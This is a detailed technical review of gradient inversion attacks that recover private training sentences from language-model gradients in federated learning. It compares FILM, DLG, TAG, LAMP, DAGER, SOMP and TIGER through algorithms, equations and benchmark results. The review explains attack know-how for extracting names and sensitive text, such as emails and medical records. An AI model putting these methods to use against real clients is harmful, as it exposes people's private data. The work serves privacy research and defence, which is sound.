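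Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of two sentences, "The cat chases the mouse." and "Let sleeping dogs lie." The token set is {Let, The, cat, chases, dogs, lie, mouse, sleeping, the, .}. The full stop occurs only at the end of a text, so strictly the embedding gradient would not show it, but an observer can add common punctuation marks by hand.

### Building one sentence

Ten tokens can form a million different sequences of length six. Real batches have more tokens and longer sentences, so an observer can't score every sequence. FILM uses beam search, which builds sentences from left to right and keeps only the best few at each step:

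1. Start a partial sentence with each token in the set that begins with a capital letter. In the example these are "Let" and "The".
2. Extend every partial sentence with every token in the set, and score each extension.
3. Keep the $k$ extensions with the highest scores, where $k$ is the beam size, and repeat from step 2 until the sentences reach a fixed length.

The position embeddings of GPT-2 reveal the length of the longest text, which gives the observer a place to stop. In their experiments Gupta and colleagues ran every search to 40 tokens. The score of a partial sentence $x$ is

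$$\log P_\theta(x) - \rho\, R_2(x)$$

where $P_\theta(x)$ is its probability under the current model, $R_2(x)$ counts the token pairs it repeats, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.

The slides by Gupta and colleagues show three of the partial sentences at each step of the example:

| Step | Partial sentences |
|---|---|
| Start | Let / The |
| Second token | Let the / The mouse / Let dogs |
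| Third token | Let the dogs / The mouse chases / Let dogs lie |
| End | Let the dogs lie. / The mouse chases the cat. / Let dogs lie sleeping. |

None of the three final sentences was in the batch. "Let the dogs lie." takes "the" from the other sentence, which the search can't prevent because the token set combines tokens from the whole batch. FILM passes the most probable of the three, "The mouse chases the cat.", to the next stage.

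The set of tokens doesn't include how often each one occurs, and beam search tends to fall into loops. FILM compensates by penalising repeated pairs of tokens. An observer who knew the counts could cross off each token after using it the right number of times. Gupta and colleagues compared penalties on repeated sequences of different lengths with this ideal case. Having no penalty was much worse, and penalising repeated pairs came closest. A penalty on pairs allows "the" to occur several times in a sentence as long as its neighbours differ, but it makes sentences that really do repeat a pair, such as "of the", harder to recover.

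A larger beam gives better sentences but needs more computation, and Gupta and colleagues chose a beam size of about 32. Even so, the search drops any sentence whose opening words score badly, even if the rest would have scored well.

### Rearranging the sentence

The last stage edits the whole sentence instead of extending it. It looks for the version with the lowest value of

$$S(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\log P_\theta(x)\Big) + \beta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x) \rVert$$

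The first term is the perplexity of the sentence $x$, which has $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The second term is the length of the gradient from training the model on $x$. Both tend to be low for a sentence the model has already learned. To check this, Gupta and colleagues took five sentences from the training data and made ten altered versions of each by swapping two tokens, ten by deleting one and ten by inserting one. The originals usually had a lower perplexity and a shorter gradient than the altered versions.

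The search runs to a fixed length, so it often continues past the point where the sentence should end. FILM therefore first cuts everything after the first punctuation mark if this lowers $S$. It then runs 200 rounds of phrase edits, cutting the sentence at several places, shuffling the pieces and keeping the best result. In another 200 rounds, it edits single tokens by swapping two, deleting one or inserting one from the token set. In the two-sentence example, swapping "mouse" and "cat" gives "The cat chases the mouse.", one of the two private sentences.

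The slides also include a messier case in which every step does some work:

| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| After the search | The chases the mouse cat fieldGar. Let the dog lay |
| Cut after the first punctuation mark | The chases the mouse cat fieldGar. |
| Phrase edits | The cat fieldGar chases the mouse. |
| Token edits | The cat Garfield chases the mouse. |

Gupta and colleagues present the second term of $S$ as a way of using information from gradients, which the beam search ignores. But the observer computes this gradient from the candidate sentence and never compares it with the gradient that the client sent. FILM therefore gets only the set of tokens and the length of the longest text from the client's gradient, and the order of the tokens depends on the model alone. If the private sentence had been "The mouse chases the cat.", the token set would have been the same, and FILM would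 have returned the same wrong sentence.

Among the values of $\beta$ tested, from 0, which uses perplexity alone, to 50, where the gradient term dominates, 1 worked best. Rearranging helped most with small batches, probably because the search result was already closer to a real sentence there.

### Quality by batch size

The experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with about 117 million parameters, and two datasets. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data. The Enron corpus consists of emails from a collapsed energy company and contains names, addresses and passwords. Gupta and colleagues split both into single sentences, 203,456 from WikiText and 31,797 from Enron. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each dataset for 90,000 steps and then attacked 20 batches at each batch size.

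The evaluation used only sentences with fewer than 40 tokens, at least one named entity (such as a person, organisation or place), and a perplexity below 50 under the original GPT-2. The perplexity limit favours the attack because it removes the sentences that a search for probable text is least likely to find. Results on unfiltered emails would probably be worse.

The FILM evaluation uses ROUGE scores, which range from 0 to 1, to measure the overlap between the output and a private sentence. ROUGE-1 compares single tokens, ROUGE-2 compares adjacent pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both sentences, with or without gaps. "The mouse chases the cat." and "The cat chases the mouse." have a ROUGE-1 of 1, a ROUGE-2 of 0.2 and a ROUGE-L of 0.67, if the full stop counts as a token and capitals matter. A sentence with the opposite meaning can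 therefore get a high ROUGE-L. The named-entity score is the share of names in the private sentence that the output reproduces exactly.

| Sentences in batch | WikiText: ROUGE-L, average (best) | WikiText: names, average | Enron: ROUGE-L, average (best) | Enron: names, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 (1.00) | 0.28 | 0.61 (1.00) | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.27 (0.47) | 0.26 | 0.31 (0.81) | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.26 (0.40) | 0.36 | 0.29 (0.74) | 0.35 |
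| 128 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.28 | 0.29 (0.72) | 0.38 |

According to the paper's main text, all the scores for a batch of one are close to 1, a near-perfect recovery. The table, from the appendix, gives averages of 0.54 and 0.61 for the same batch size. The main text's claim fits the best of the 20 batches, which scored 1.00 on every measure for both datasets. The averages are what an observer should expect from one attempt, which is roughly half of the sentence in the right order.

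The average drops by half between 1 and 16 sentences and then stays level up to 128, but FILM may not work equally well at 16 and 128. An output has to resemble only one sentence in the batch to score, and a fluent sentence on a common subject is more likely to do so by chance when the batch has 128.

In the best WikiText result at a batch size of 128, the private sentence was about a remastered game due out on PlayStation 4, Xbox One and PC on November 4, 2016. FILM returned a sentence about a game released on those platforms and on PlayStation 3, with a PC version in North America on November 18th, 2014. At a batch size of 16, the best result described the right tropical storm but gave the month as September instead of August. The search can only use tokens from the recovered set, so "September" must have come from another sentence in the batch. An observer has no way to tell which details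 came from other sentences.

The Enron averages are about the same as those for WikiText at large batch sizes, but the best Enron results are much better. One sentence, about the company's dismissal of its chief financial officer Andrew Fastow, gave the best result at batch sizes 16 and 128. It reads like a news report, and employees probably forwarded such reports many times, so the model may have trained on many copies of it.

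The average share of recovered names hardly changes with the batch size. Each sentence has only a few names, so the score for one batch is often 0 or 1, and the standard deviation for a single WikiText sentence (0.35) is larger than the average. The token set already contains nearly all the pieces of the names in the batch. The later stages add the relationships between the names, which FILM often gets wrong.

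Gupta and colleagues did not test longer passages, classification tasks or batches of more than 128 sentences.

### Why training makes the attack stronger

Attacks that reconstruct images usually get harder as the model trains, because the loss and the gradients shrink towards zero. FILM still works with small gradients, because it only needs the gradient rows for the batch's tokens to be non-zero. Training also improves the language model that FILM uses to search for sentences. The average ROUGE-L was 0.41 with the original GPT-2, before any training on private text, and 0.53 after fine-tuning on WikiText.

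The text describing this experiment gives a batch size of 16, but the figure caption gives 1. Only a batch size of 1 fits the other results, since the fine-tuned model averaged 0.54 there and 0.27 with 16 sentences.

One test sentence describes a stingray that looks for food by day and by night. Before fine-tuning, FILM recovered mostly the right words but repeated them in loops such as "at night during night day during day". After 20,000 steps the sentence was nearly right, and after 40,000 it was exact. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialized GPT-2. Before training, the output was little more than repetitions of "the", "at" and "night", and after 80,000 steps the sentence was still scrambled. But on average, the gap between the two models narrowed with training.

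Gupta and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model memorising the client's individual sentences. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the subjects and style of the data, including oddities such as WikiText's "@-@" for a hyphen, and this would help the search even with sentences the model had never seen. Some evidence supports memorisation. The fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 7.60 on its training sentences and 11.11 on held-out ones. With a tenfold higher learning rate, the gap widened, with perplexities of 6.03 and 12.21, and the attack worked slightly better.

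Another test suggests the opposite, because the attack worked equally well whether the training set had 5,000 sentences or 200,000, though a model should memorise a small dataset more thoroughly. Gupta and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out data began to fall, which may have limited memorisation on the small sets. They also held back 2,000 sentences from each dataset for evaluation. Attacking those sentences with the fine-tuned model would separate the two effects, because the model has learned their style but not their content.

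Memorisation can only help if the model has already trained on the sentence when the observer attacks. At 16 sentences per step, 90,000 steps go over the WikiText data about seven times. A hospital that joins every round with the same files could be in a similar position, but a phone that takes part once is not. The result for the original GPT-2 is a better estimate of the phone's risk, though other users' similar text might make the attack somewhat more successful. A client that takes part once but makes many local passes before it reports is an exception, because the model it sends back has already trained on its text several times. An observer could run the search with that model instead of the one the server sent out.

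### What the token set adds

To measure how much the token set helped, Gupta and colleagues ran two versions of the beam search on the fine-tuned model, one limited to the set and one using the whole vocabulary. Both versions started from the same opening words.

The token set helped a great deal with small batches. With larger ones, it improved the sentence scores less but still led to many more correct names. A single sentence of fewer than 40 tokens rules out more than 99.9% of GPT-2's vocabulary, which leaves the model few wrong tokens to choose from. A batch of 128 sentences contains most of the common words in English, so restricting the model to those words changes its output little. The set still includes the batch's rare names, which a model would seldom guess without it.

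At large batch sizes, much of FILM's sentence score comes from the model rather than the gradient. The comparison probably overstates the model's share somewhat, because the version without the token set still started from opening words that an observer would normally get from the gradient.

The client's gradient contains information about word order. Shrikanth and colleagues use it, and they also check finished sentences against the gradient. FILM does neither, and the lack of a check matters most when an observer tries to recover more than one sentence.

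### Searching the same batch repeatedly

Each run of FILM gives one sentence. To get more, an observer can repeat the search with an added penalty on phrases from earlier results. Gupta and colleagues did this up to 100 times on batches of 16 sentences. They counted an output as a good recovery if its ROUGE-L with a private sentence was above 0.25. Recall here is the share of the batch's sentences with at least one good recovery, and precision is the share of outputs that are good recoveries.

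| Searches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

After 100 searches, the observer had partly recovered about five of the 16 sentences, but only about seven of the 100 outputs were good. The second 50 searches added less than one sentence on average.

The threshold is also low. The average output for a batch of 16 WikiText sentences has a ROUGE-L of 0.27, so an average output roughly meets it. In one example, the private sentence was about a man who died in a mysterious plane crash in 1959 on the way to Bangui. FILM's version kept the plane crash but changed the man's name to Fox, the year to 2015 and the destination to "Guadalcanal, Puerto Rico".

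An observer can't calculate ROUGE-L without the private text, so it would have to pick the seven good outputs some other way. Gupta and colleagues leave this problem open. The score $S$ is a poor guide, since any fluent sentence scores well. It would be better to compare each candidate's gradient with the one the client sent.

### The 2026 re-run

Shrikanth and colleagues ran FILM as a baseline for their own attack. They used Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on film reviews, Enron emails and medical articles. The observer was another client, who saw the average gradient of between 4 and 32 clients. The smallest test had 32 texts of up to 8 tokens, and the largest had 4,096 texts of up to 16. FILM did not recover any sentence exactly in any test.

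All three models have separate embedding and output matrices, so the token sets contained no wrong tokens, and the search must be the main cause of the failure. The sets did lack tokens that occur only at the end of a text. In the test with 128 film-review texts on Pythia-160M, these missing tokens made at least 55 texts impossible for the search to find, but it could have found up to 73 others.

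Shrikanth and colleagues ran as many FILM searches as there were private texts and banned token pairs that had already been used. They matched each output with at most one private text, so several rough versions of the same sentence counted only once. They also dropped the rule that a sentence must start with a capital letter, and used the model to choose the most probable opening tokens from the set.

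The main caveat is that they used the pretrained models without training them on the private data, which they acknowledge removes the benefit of memorisation. The fair comparison is with the original GPT-2 in the 2022 experiments, which also performed poorly. With batches of two to eight sentences, even the best of ten outputs was a loose paraphrase or a fragment.

Memorisation might have raised the partial scores in the re-run, but it probably would not have produced exact sentences at these batch sizes. An exact sentence has a ROUGE-L of 1.00, and the best score in the 2022 experiments on batches of 16 or more sentences was 0.81. FILM's single search therefore found no exact sentence in any of those 120 batches, even after the model had trained on the private text for 90,000 steps.

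## Cost and accuracy compared with gradient matching

FILM recovers the token set quickly and almost without error, and its failures come from the later search for word order. Gradient matching, the main alternative, searches for the words and their order at the same time. It needs far more computation and often gets even the words wrong, but it can use the gradient of any layer, so it also works when clients send no embedding gradient.

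### How gradient matching recovers text

Zhu and colleagues call their method Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG). It treats the label as unknown too, so the observer adjusts a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ together:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x', y') - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y) \big\rVert^2$$

Each gradient-matching step needs a forward and a backward pass to get the dummy gradient, then another pass to differentiate the distance with respect to $x'$ and $y'$. That last pass differentiates a gradient, so the model must be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a randomly initialised BERT with three sentences from a conference website. The recovered text was nearly complete after 30 iterations, each with up to 20 smaller steps.

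Reordering the texts in a batch doesn't change the gradient, so a batch of eight texts has 40,320 equally good solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that gradient matching converged too slowly when it updated the whole batch at once, so they updated one example at a time instead. Recovering the token set avoids this problem, because the order of the texts doesn't affect which rows of the embedding gradient are zero.

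### One scan against thousands of passes

BERT-base, the model used in most tests of gradient matching on text, has an embedding matrix with 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, about 23 million in all. To read the token set, the observer compares each number in the matrix's gradient with zero once. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, and the time doesn't depend on the length of the texts or the size of the batch.

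All of the model's roughly 110 million parameters except the embedding matrix are used in multiplications for every token, so one forward pass over a 20-token sentence takes about 1.7 billion multiplications. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so computing a dummy gradient takes about 5 billion, and differentiating the distance roughly triples that to 15 billion. At 2,500 steps, a common setting, reconstructing one sentence takes nearly 40 trillion multiplications, more than a million times the number of comparisons in the scan. These are rough estimates, but the gap is much larger than any likely error in them.

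Reading the rows also always gives the same result, whereas the result of gradient matching depends on where it starts. Gupta and colleagues ran DLG on GPT-2 with a sentence about the construction of Fort Oswego. DLG corrected the dummy input when it differed from the private sentence by one word, but when several tokens were wrong, it lost words that had been right at the start, including "Oswego River". They found that DLG succeeded only when the dummy input started within a word or two of the private sentence, and an observer would not have such a starting point.

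### How much the token set narrows the search

Suppose the private sentence has 20 tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of possible strings is

$$50{,}257^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

If the observer has a set of 300 tokens, which a batch of 16 sentences could easily produce, the number falls to

$$300^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{49}$$

The observer now needs about 8.2 bits of information per position instead of 15.6, so the set supplies nearly half of the total, before counting any knowledge of the language.

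For a batch with a single sentence and no repeated words, the set has 20 tokens and only their order is unknown. The $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders are too many to try one by one, but a language model rules out most of them, and the gradient can help choose among the rest.

### Gradient matching with a known token set

Dang and colleagues measured how much RLG's token set helps gradient matching. They used the 402 short speech recordings on which they had tested RLG, and tried to recover each transcript in full and in order, without a language model. The unknowns at each position were a vector representing the audio and a row of probabilities over the possible tokens. Using RLG's set reduced each row from 16,000 entries to one per token in the set.

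| Method | Unknowns | Exact transcripts | Word errors per true word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 130,000 | 1.8% | more than 1 |
| Matching with the token set | 20,000 | 51.9% | 0.284 |
| Same, best of up to five tries | 20,000 | 97.5% | 0.010 |

The number of unknowns fell by 110,000, which corresponds to about seven word pieces per transcript, so almost all of the remaining 20,000 describe the audio. The set therefore nearly eliminated the discrete part of the problem, which gradient descent handles worst.

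If each try succeeded independently with a probability of 51.9%, at least one of five would succeed in 97.4% of cases, which is about the gain seen from repeated tries. Failures therefore seem to come from unlucky starting points, not from transcripts that are impossible to recover. The observer can also tell which try worked without private data, because *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* selects the one with the smallest gradient distance.

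These transcripts were at most 50 characters long, and the model had trained for only a few steps. On a subset of 56 recordings, the method became less effective as training went on, but it still recovered around 40% of the transcripts exactly.

### FILM against DLG and TAG

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, changed the distance that DLG minimises. Most entries in a transformer's gradient are close to zero and a few are large, so the large ones dominate a squared distance. TAG adds the sum of the absolute differences, weighted more heavily for layers near the input:

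$$\lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert_2 + \alpha\, \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert_1$$

Here $\nabla W'$ is the dummy gradient of a layer, $\nabla W$ is the observed one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight for that layer. Over three datasets, TAG recovered an average of 29% of the tokens on a four-layer BERT and 50% on BERT-large. With a six-layer BERT, it recovered 34% of the tokens in sentences of about ten words and 23% in texts of about fifty words.

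Gupta and colleagues ran DLG, TAG and FILM on GPT-2. The table gives average scores over 20 samples of WikiText.

| Sentences in batch | ROUGE-L: DLG | TAG | FILM | Names recovered: DLG | TAG | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

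TAG lost most of its score when the number of sentences rose from one to four, and at four it recovered almost no pairs of adjacent words. But with a single sentence, TAG recovered 43% of the names and FILM recovered 25%. On the Enron emails, the figures were 45% and 35%. A gradient contains direct evidence about a name, but FILM's language model tends to choose probable words, so it may leave the name out of the sentence even when the name is in the token set.

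The comparison favours FILM in two ways. FILM's search used a language model that had trained on the private sentences, while DLG and TAG use no language model. Unlike the speech experiment, the table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the token sets from the benefit of the language model. FILM's token sets also suit a model with separate input and output matrices better than they suit the real GPT-2.

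### Matching combined with discrete search

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) adds a language model to gradient matching. After every 75 matching steps, it tries 200 random rearrangements of the text, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase. It keeps a rearrangement if it lowers the sum of the gradient distance and a weighted measure of the sentence's improbability under GPT-2. FILM's rearranging stage uses only the model, but LAMP also checks each change against the client's gradient.

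LAMP, which adds a language model to gradient matching, was tested on BERT-base with single sentences of about five to nine words from linguistics books. It scored 89.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 78.9 for TAG, and 51.9 on ROUGE-2, which depends on word order, compared with 10.2 for TAG. Without the language model, LAMP's ROUGE-2 was 26.6. LAMP recovered one private sentence, "mary has never kissed a man who is taller than john", exactly. TAG recovered most of its words in the wrong order and added "seem" and "mph". Gradient matching can add wrong words when it rounds a vector to the nearest token, whereas analytical attacks can rule out absent tokens because their rows in the embedding gradient are exactly zero.

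LAMP scored lower on longer texts and larger batches. Its ROUGE-2 was 16.3 on single film reviews of 14 to 27 words and 21.8 on batches of four short sentences, even with the better of its two distance measures. *SOMP* (2026) argues that early text attacks in general are limited to short texts or lightly averaged gradients because they rely on outside language models.

LAMP also needs tuning. Balunović and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings on sentences from the same dataset, and the best distance measure changed with the batch size. On a BERT that had already trained on the task, ROUGE-1 fell from 87.5 to 40.3 for one version of LAMP, but only from 89.6 to 85.8 for the version based on the angle between gradients. Small gradients probably explain the difference, because the angle doesn't depend on their size.

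LAMP is meant for a harder setting than FILM is. Balunović and colleagues assume that clients don't train the embedding matrix, because its gradient would reveal the words in the text, though not their order. They also assume that the client trains a yes-or-no classifier and that the observer knows the label or can try both. In next-token training, the labels are the private text. *TIGER* (2026) reports a failed attempt to adapt LAMP to this case without known labels.

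The published run times cover different models and hardware, so only large differences mean much:

| Method | Model | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLG, token set only | speech decoder | under 5 minutes per transcript | CPU |
| FILM | GPT-2 | under 1 minute per sentence | RTX 2080 Ti GPU |
| DLG, TAG and LAMP | BERT-base and smaller | about 5 to 10 minutes per sentence | RTX 2080 Ti GPU |
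| LAMP | BERT-large | about 30 minutes per sentence | RTX 3090 Ti GPU |
| Matching with RLG's set | speech decoder | 10 minutes to 1 hour per try | one GPU |

The times per sentence for LAMP and the attacks compared with it are the total time of an experiment divided by its 100 sentences. On the same type of GPU, FILM was therefore at least five times faster per sentence. Running FILM 100 times on one batch, as Gupta and colleagues did to recover several sentences, could still take more than an hour. *DAGER*, which tests tokens against the gradients of attention layers, takes less than eight minutes for a GPT-2 batch of any size.

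### Why dropout hampers matching but not reading

If the client trains with dropout, some of the values in its model are set to zero. An observer who guesses the private text exactly but computes its gradient without dropout therefore gets a different gradient from the client's. The distance between the two gradients is no longer zero, and a wrong text may give a closer match. DLG, TAG and LAMP were all tested with dropout switched off.

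*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* presents GRAB, an attack that optimizes the unknown dropout pattern along with the dummy text. The pattern starts out random, and its values stay between 0 and 1. Beam search then reorders the tokens by gradient distance, without an outside language model. The two stages alternate for up to 10,000 matching steps in total.

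On BERT-large with dropout on and the embedding matrix frozen, GRAB reached a ROUGE-1 of 84.8 on single short sentences, compared with 64.6 when it did not learn the dropout pattern and 76.4 for a tuned LAMP. Learning the pattern helped more on RoBERTa-large, a similar model, where it raised the score from 7.1 to 74.1. GRAB also works on larger batches, but with 128 sentences its ROUGE-1 was 39.7 and its ROUGE-2 was 13.6.

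An observer who reads the embedding gradient does not need to know the dropout pattern. Dropout acts after the lookup, so the row of any token the client never looked up is still exactly zero. Dropout can remove some coordinates from the row of a token that does occur, but at the usual rate of 10%, the probability of losing all 768 coordinates of a single occurrence is $0.1^{768}$. Even with dropout, a negative entry in an output bias gradient proves that its token was a prediction target. RLG also needs no adjustment, since it never computes the hidden states.

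### What the precision covers

A perfect token set shows exactly which tokens the client trained on, but not their order or which text each came from. Gradient matching is meant to recover all three, so LAMP's ROUGE-2 of 51.9 and the embedding scan's token precision of 1.00 measure different things. ROUGE-1 is the closer comparison because it ignores order.

If a hospital trains on 32 patient records at once and the recovered set of words includes a surname and "chemotherapy", the observer knows that both words occur in the batch but not whether they come from the same record.

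## Token tests on the gradients of other layers

A client that does not train its embedding matrix sends no embedding gradient, but its attention gradients still reveal the tokens. *DAGER* (2024) tests every vocabulary entry against these gradients and also recovers the word order. It needs no language model or labels, so it works even when the client trains a binary classifier, whose output matrix contains nothing about the words.

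### The span of an attention gradient

An attention layer multiplies the vectors it receives by three weight matrices, the query, key and value projections. Together they determine how much each position takes from the others, and what it takes. Let $Z$ be a table of the vectors that enter the layer, with one row per token in the batch, and let $U$ be the weights of one projection, so that its output is $O = ZU$. The chain rule gives

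$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial U} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial O}$$

Every column of this gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors. If the batch has fewer than $d$ tokens and the rows of $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial O$ are linearly independent, the columns span the same subspace as the input vectors. An unrelated vector almost certainly lies outside that subspace.

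The output-matrix gradient that RLG uses has the same form, but RLG has to work without knowing the hidden states. At the first attention layer, an observer with the parameters can compute every possible row of $Z$, because each one depends only on a token and, in models like GPT-2, its position. The observer takes each candidate vector $z$ and measures its distance from the subspace:

$$D(z) = \lVert z - \Pi z \rVert$$

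Here $\Pi$ is the projection onto the subspace, which the observer gets from a singular value decomposition of the gradient. In exact arithmetic, a token in the model's input has a distance of zero. *DAGER* allows for rounding by accepting any token whose distance is below $10^{-5}$.

Suppose the toy model's first attention layer reads the embedding rows unchanged. For "the cat sat", the rows for "the" and "cat" span a plane in three-dimensional space.

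| Token | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|
| the | 0 |
| cat | 0 |
| dog | 0.13 |
| sat | 0.85 |
| ran | 0.80 |

"Dog" comes closest to passing of the other three because its embedding resembles that of "cat", but still fails. "Sat" fails too, because it appears only as a target. The value projection is the safest choice for testing the first word of a text, because the first position of a GPT-style model can attend only to itself. Its query therefore has no effect on the loss and contributes nothing to the query gradient.

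### From tokens to sentences

For GPT-style models, the attack rebuilds the texts from left to right:

1. Test every token at every position against the first layer's gradient. This gives a list of possible tokens for each position and the length of the longest text. In a model with rotary embeddings, one list serves all positions.
2. Run each possible first token through the first transformer layer, and test the resulting vector against the attention gradient of the second layer. Keep the tokens that pass.
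3. Extend each surviving prefix with every token on the list for the next position, test the new vector in the same way, and keep the prefixes that pass.
4. Stop when no prefix can grow any further, and return the best matches.

The vector that enters the second layer at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens, so the observer can check a prefix without knowing the rest of the text. Unlike FILM, the span test does not favor probable sentences.

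In one example with GPT-2, a batch of 32 texts had 391 tokens. The first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test left exactly the 32 correct ones.

The next table gives the average ROUGE-1 (out of 100) on film reviews of roughly 10 to 27 words.

| Reviews in batch | GPT-2 ($d = 768$) | LLaMA-2 7B ($d = 4{,}096$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
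| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

ROUGE-2, which depends on word order, was within two points of these figures throughout. On GPT-2, the attack recovered single court documents of 512 tokens perfectly, while LAMP scored 10.1. However, the attack is slow for large batches on large models, taking about five hours for a batch of 128 reviews on LLaMA-2 with one A100 GPU.

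In BERT-style models every position attends to every other, so the observer can test only whole sentences. The number of possible token combinations grows exponentially with sentence length, and when there are more than 10 million, *DAGER* samples 10 million of them. It recovered one or two short sentences perfectly from BERT's gradients, but its ROUGE-1 on batches of eight film reviews was 37.1.

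### Why the test stops at the hidden dimension

Once the batch contains $d$ independent input vectors, the gradient's columns span the whole space. Every vector then has a distance of zero, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test. In the toy model, the inputs from the text "the cat sat the dog ran" span all three dimensions, so "ran" passes although it is never an input.

Close to the limit, *DAGER* still recovers some text by keeping at most $d - 20$ directions and discarding the weakest. With 128 short sentences on GPT-2, this raised ROUGE-1 from 0 to 30.3.

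Strictly, the limit applies to the number of distinct input vectors. In a model with rotary embeddings, a repeated token gives the same first-layer vector each time, so it takes up only one dimension. In the second layer, each vector depends on the whole prefix, so nearly every token adds a dimension.

The limit on tokens per batch is much lower when clients fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to them. The gradient of $A$ still combines the layer's input vectors, but it has only $r$ columns, where $r$ is the client's chosen rank, so the batch must have no more than $r$ tokens. With $r = 256$ and batches of four reviews, *DAGER* scored about 95. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the usual range of $r$ as 1 to 64, and a rank of 64 covers only four texts of 16 tokens. $B$ also normally starts at zero,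 which makes the first gradient of $A$ zero, so the *DAGER* experiment trained for three epochs before the attack. *FedSpy-LLM* instead uses the subspace to guide gradient matching, with a penalty for directions that the LoRA gradient leaves undetermined.

### Separating texts by their gradients

*SOMP* (March 2026) uses the span only to rank tokens, and makes the final decision by comparing whole gradients. It splits the first layer's query gradient into one slice for each of the layer's parallel attention heads. It scores a token by its distance from the heads' subspaces, by how consistent the heads are, and by a pattern of near-zero values in the gradient of the feed-forward layer. A beam search then builds candidate sentences from the best 960 to 3,200 tokens, using the second layer's subspaces and a fluency score.

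The last stage computes the gradient $g_i$ that each candidate sentence would produce and looks for a few candidates that together explain the client's gradient:

$$g_{\text{client}} \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, g_i$$

This stage picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to the observed one, fits the weight $\alpha_i$, subtracts the weighted gradient, and repeats on the remainder until it has as many sentences as the batch. Removing this stage hurt the results more than removing any other part.

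The advantage was largest for long film reviews, cut at 512 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores on GPT-J-6B.

| Reviews in batch | *DAGER* | *SOMP* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |

With 16 reviews, the scores were 31.6 and 76.4. The paper labels both as ROUGE-L, but the scores it labels ROUGE-L at smaller batch sizes equal the ROUGE-2 scores above.

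The hidden dimension can't explain the fall in the middle column, because two reviews have at most 1,024 tokens and GPT-J's hidden dimension is 4,096. *DAGER* recovered 128 shorter reviews almost perfectly on LLaMA-2 7B, which has the same hidden dimension. The *SOMP* experiments used a reimplementation of *DAGER*, so the table probably overstates the difference between the methods. The speed advantage of *SOMP* also depends on the beam width. On 16 long reviews with GPT-2, *SOMP* took 672 seconds with a beam of 4 and 1,308 with a beam of 16, against 1,127 for *DAGER*. Wider beams are more accurate. In a test with eight reviews on GPT-J, widening the beam from 4 to 12 raised the score from 59.9 to 79.3.

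### Minimising the distance instead of testing it

A pass-or-fail test depends on tiny distances, which noise and rounding disturb. *TIGER* (June 2026) therefore treats the distance as a quantity to minimise. For a GPT-style model, it recovers one token at a time, starting from random vectors and adjusting each one to lower the sum

$$\sum_{l=1}^{15} D_l\!\left(\frac{z^{(l)}}{\lVert z^{(l)} \rVert}\right)^{2}$$

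where $z^{(l)}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ after the recovered prefix and $D_l$ is its distance from that layer's gradient subspace. Dividing by the length stops the search from shrinking the vector to zero. The attack runs 500 starting points for 3,000 steps each, keeps the best result, and takes the nearest token. It also has to know the batch size and the length of every text, which the span test finds for itself.

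On Gemma-3-4B, with texts of 16 tokens and batches of one to eight texts, *TIGER* scored between 92.2 and 99.1 on ROUGE-1, and the span test scored between 85.8 and 93.7. When the client added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to each gradient entry, the span test fell to zero, while *TIGER* scored 97.4 on one text and 83.9 on eight. With a standard deviation of $10^{-3}$, *TIGER* still scored 71.1 on one text, but only 19.4 on eight.

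The zeros probably reflect the fixed threshold. When the gradient is noisy, *DAGER* averages the distance over several layers, and it scored 74.0 this way on single reviews with GPT-2 and noise of $10^{-5}$. The two results are hard to compare because the same noise level can be relatively larger in one model than in another. Reports on 16-bit gradients also conflict. *TIGER* found that the span test recovered nothing from them, while *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for LLaMA-3.1 8B at 16-bit precision.

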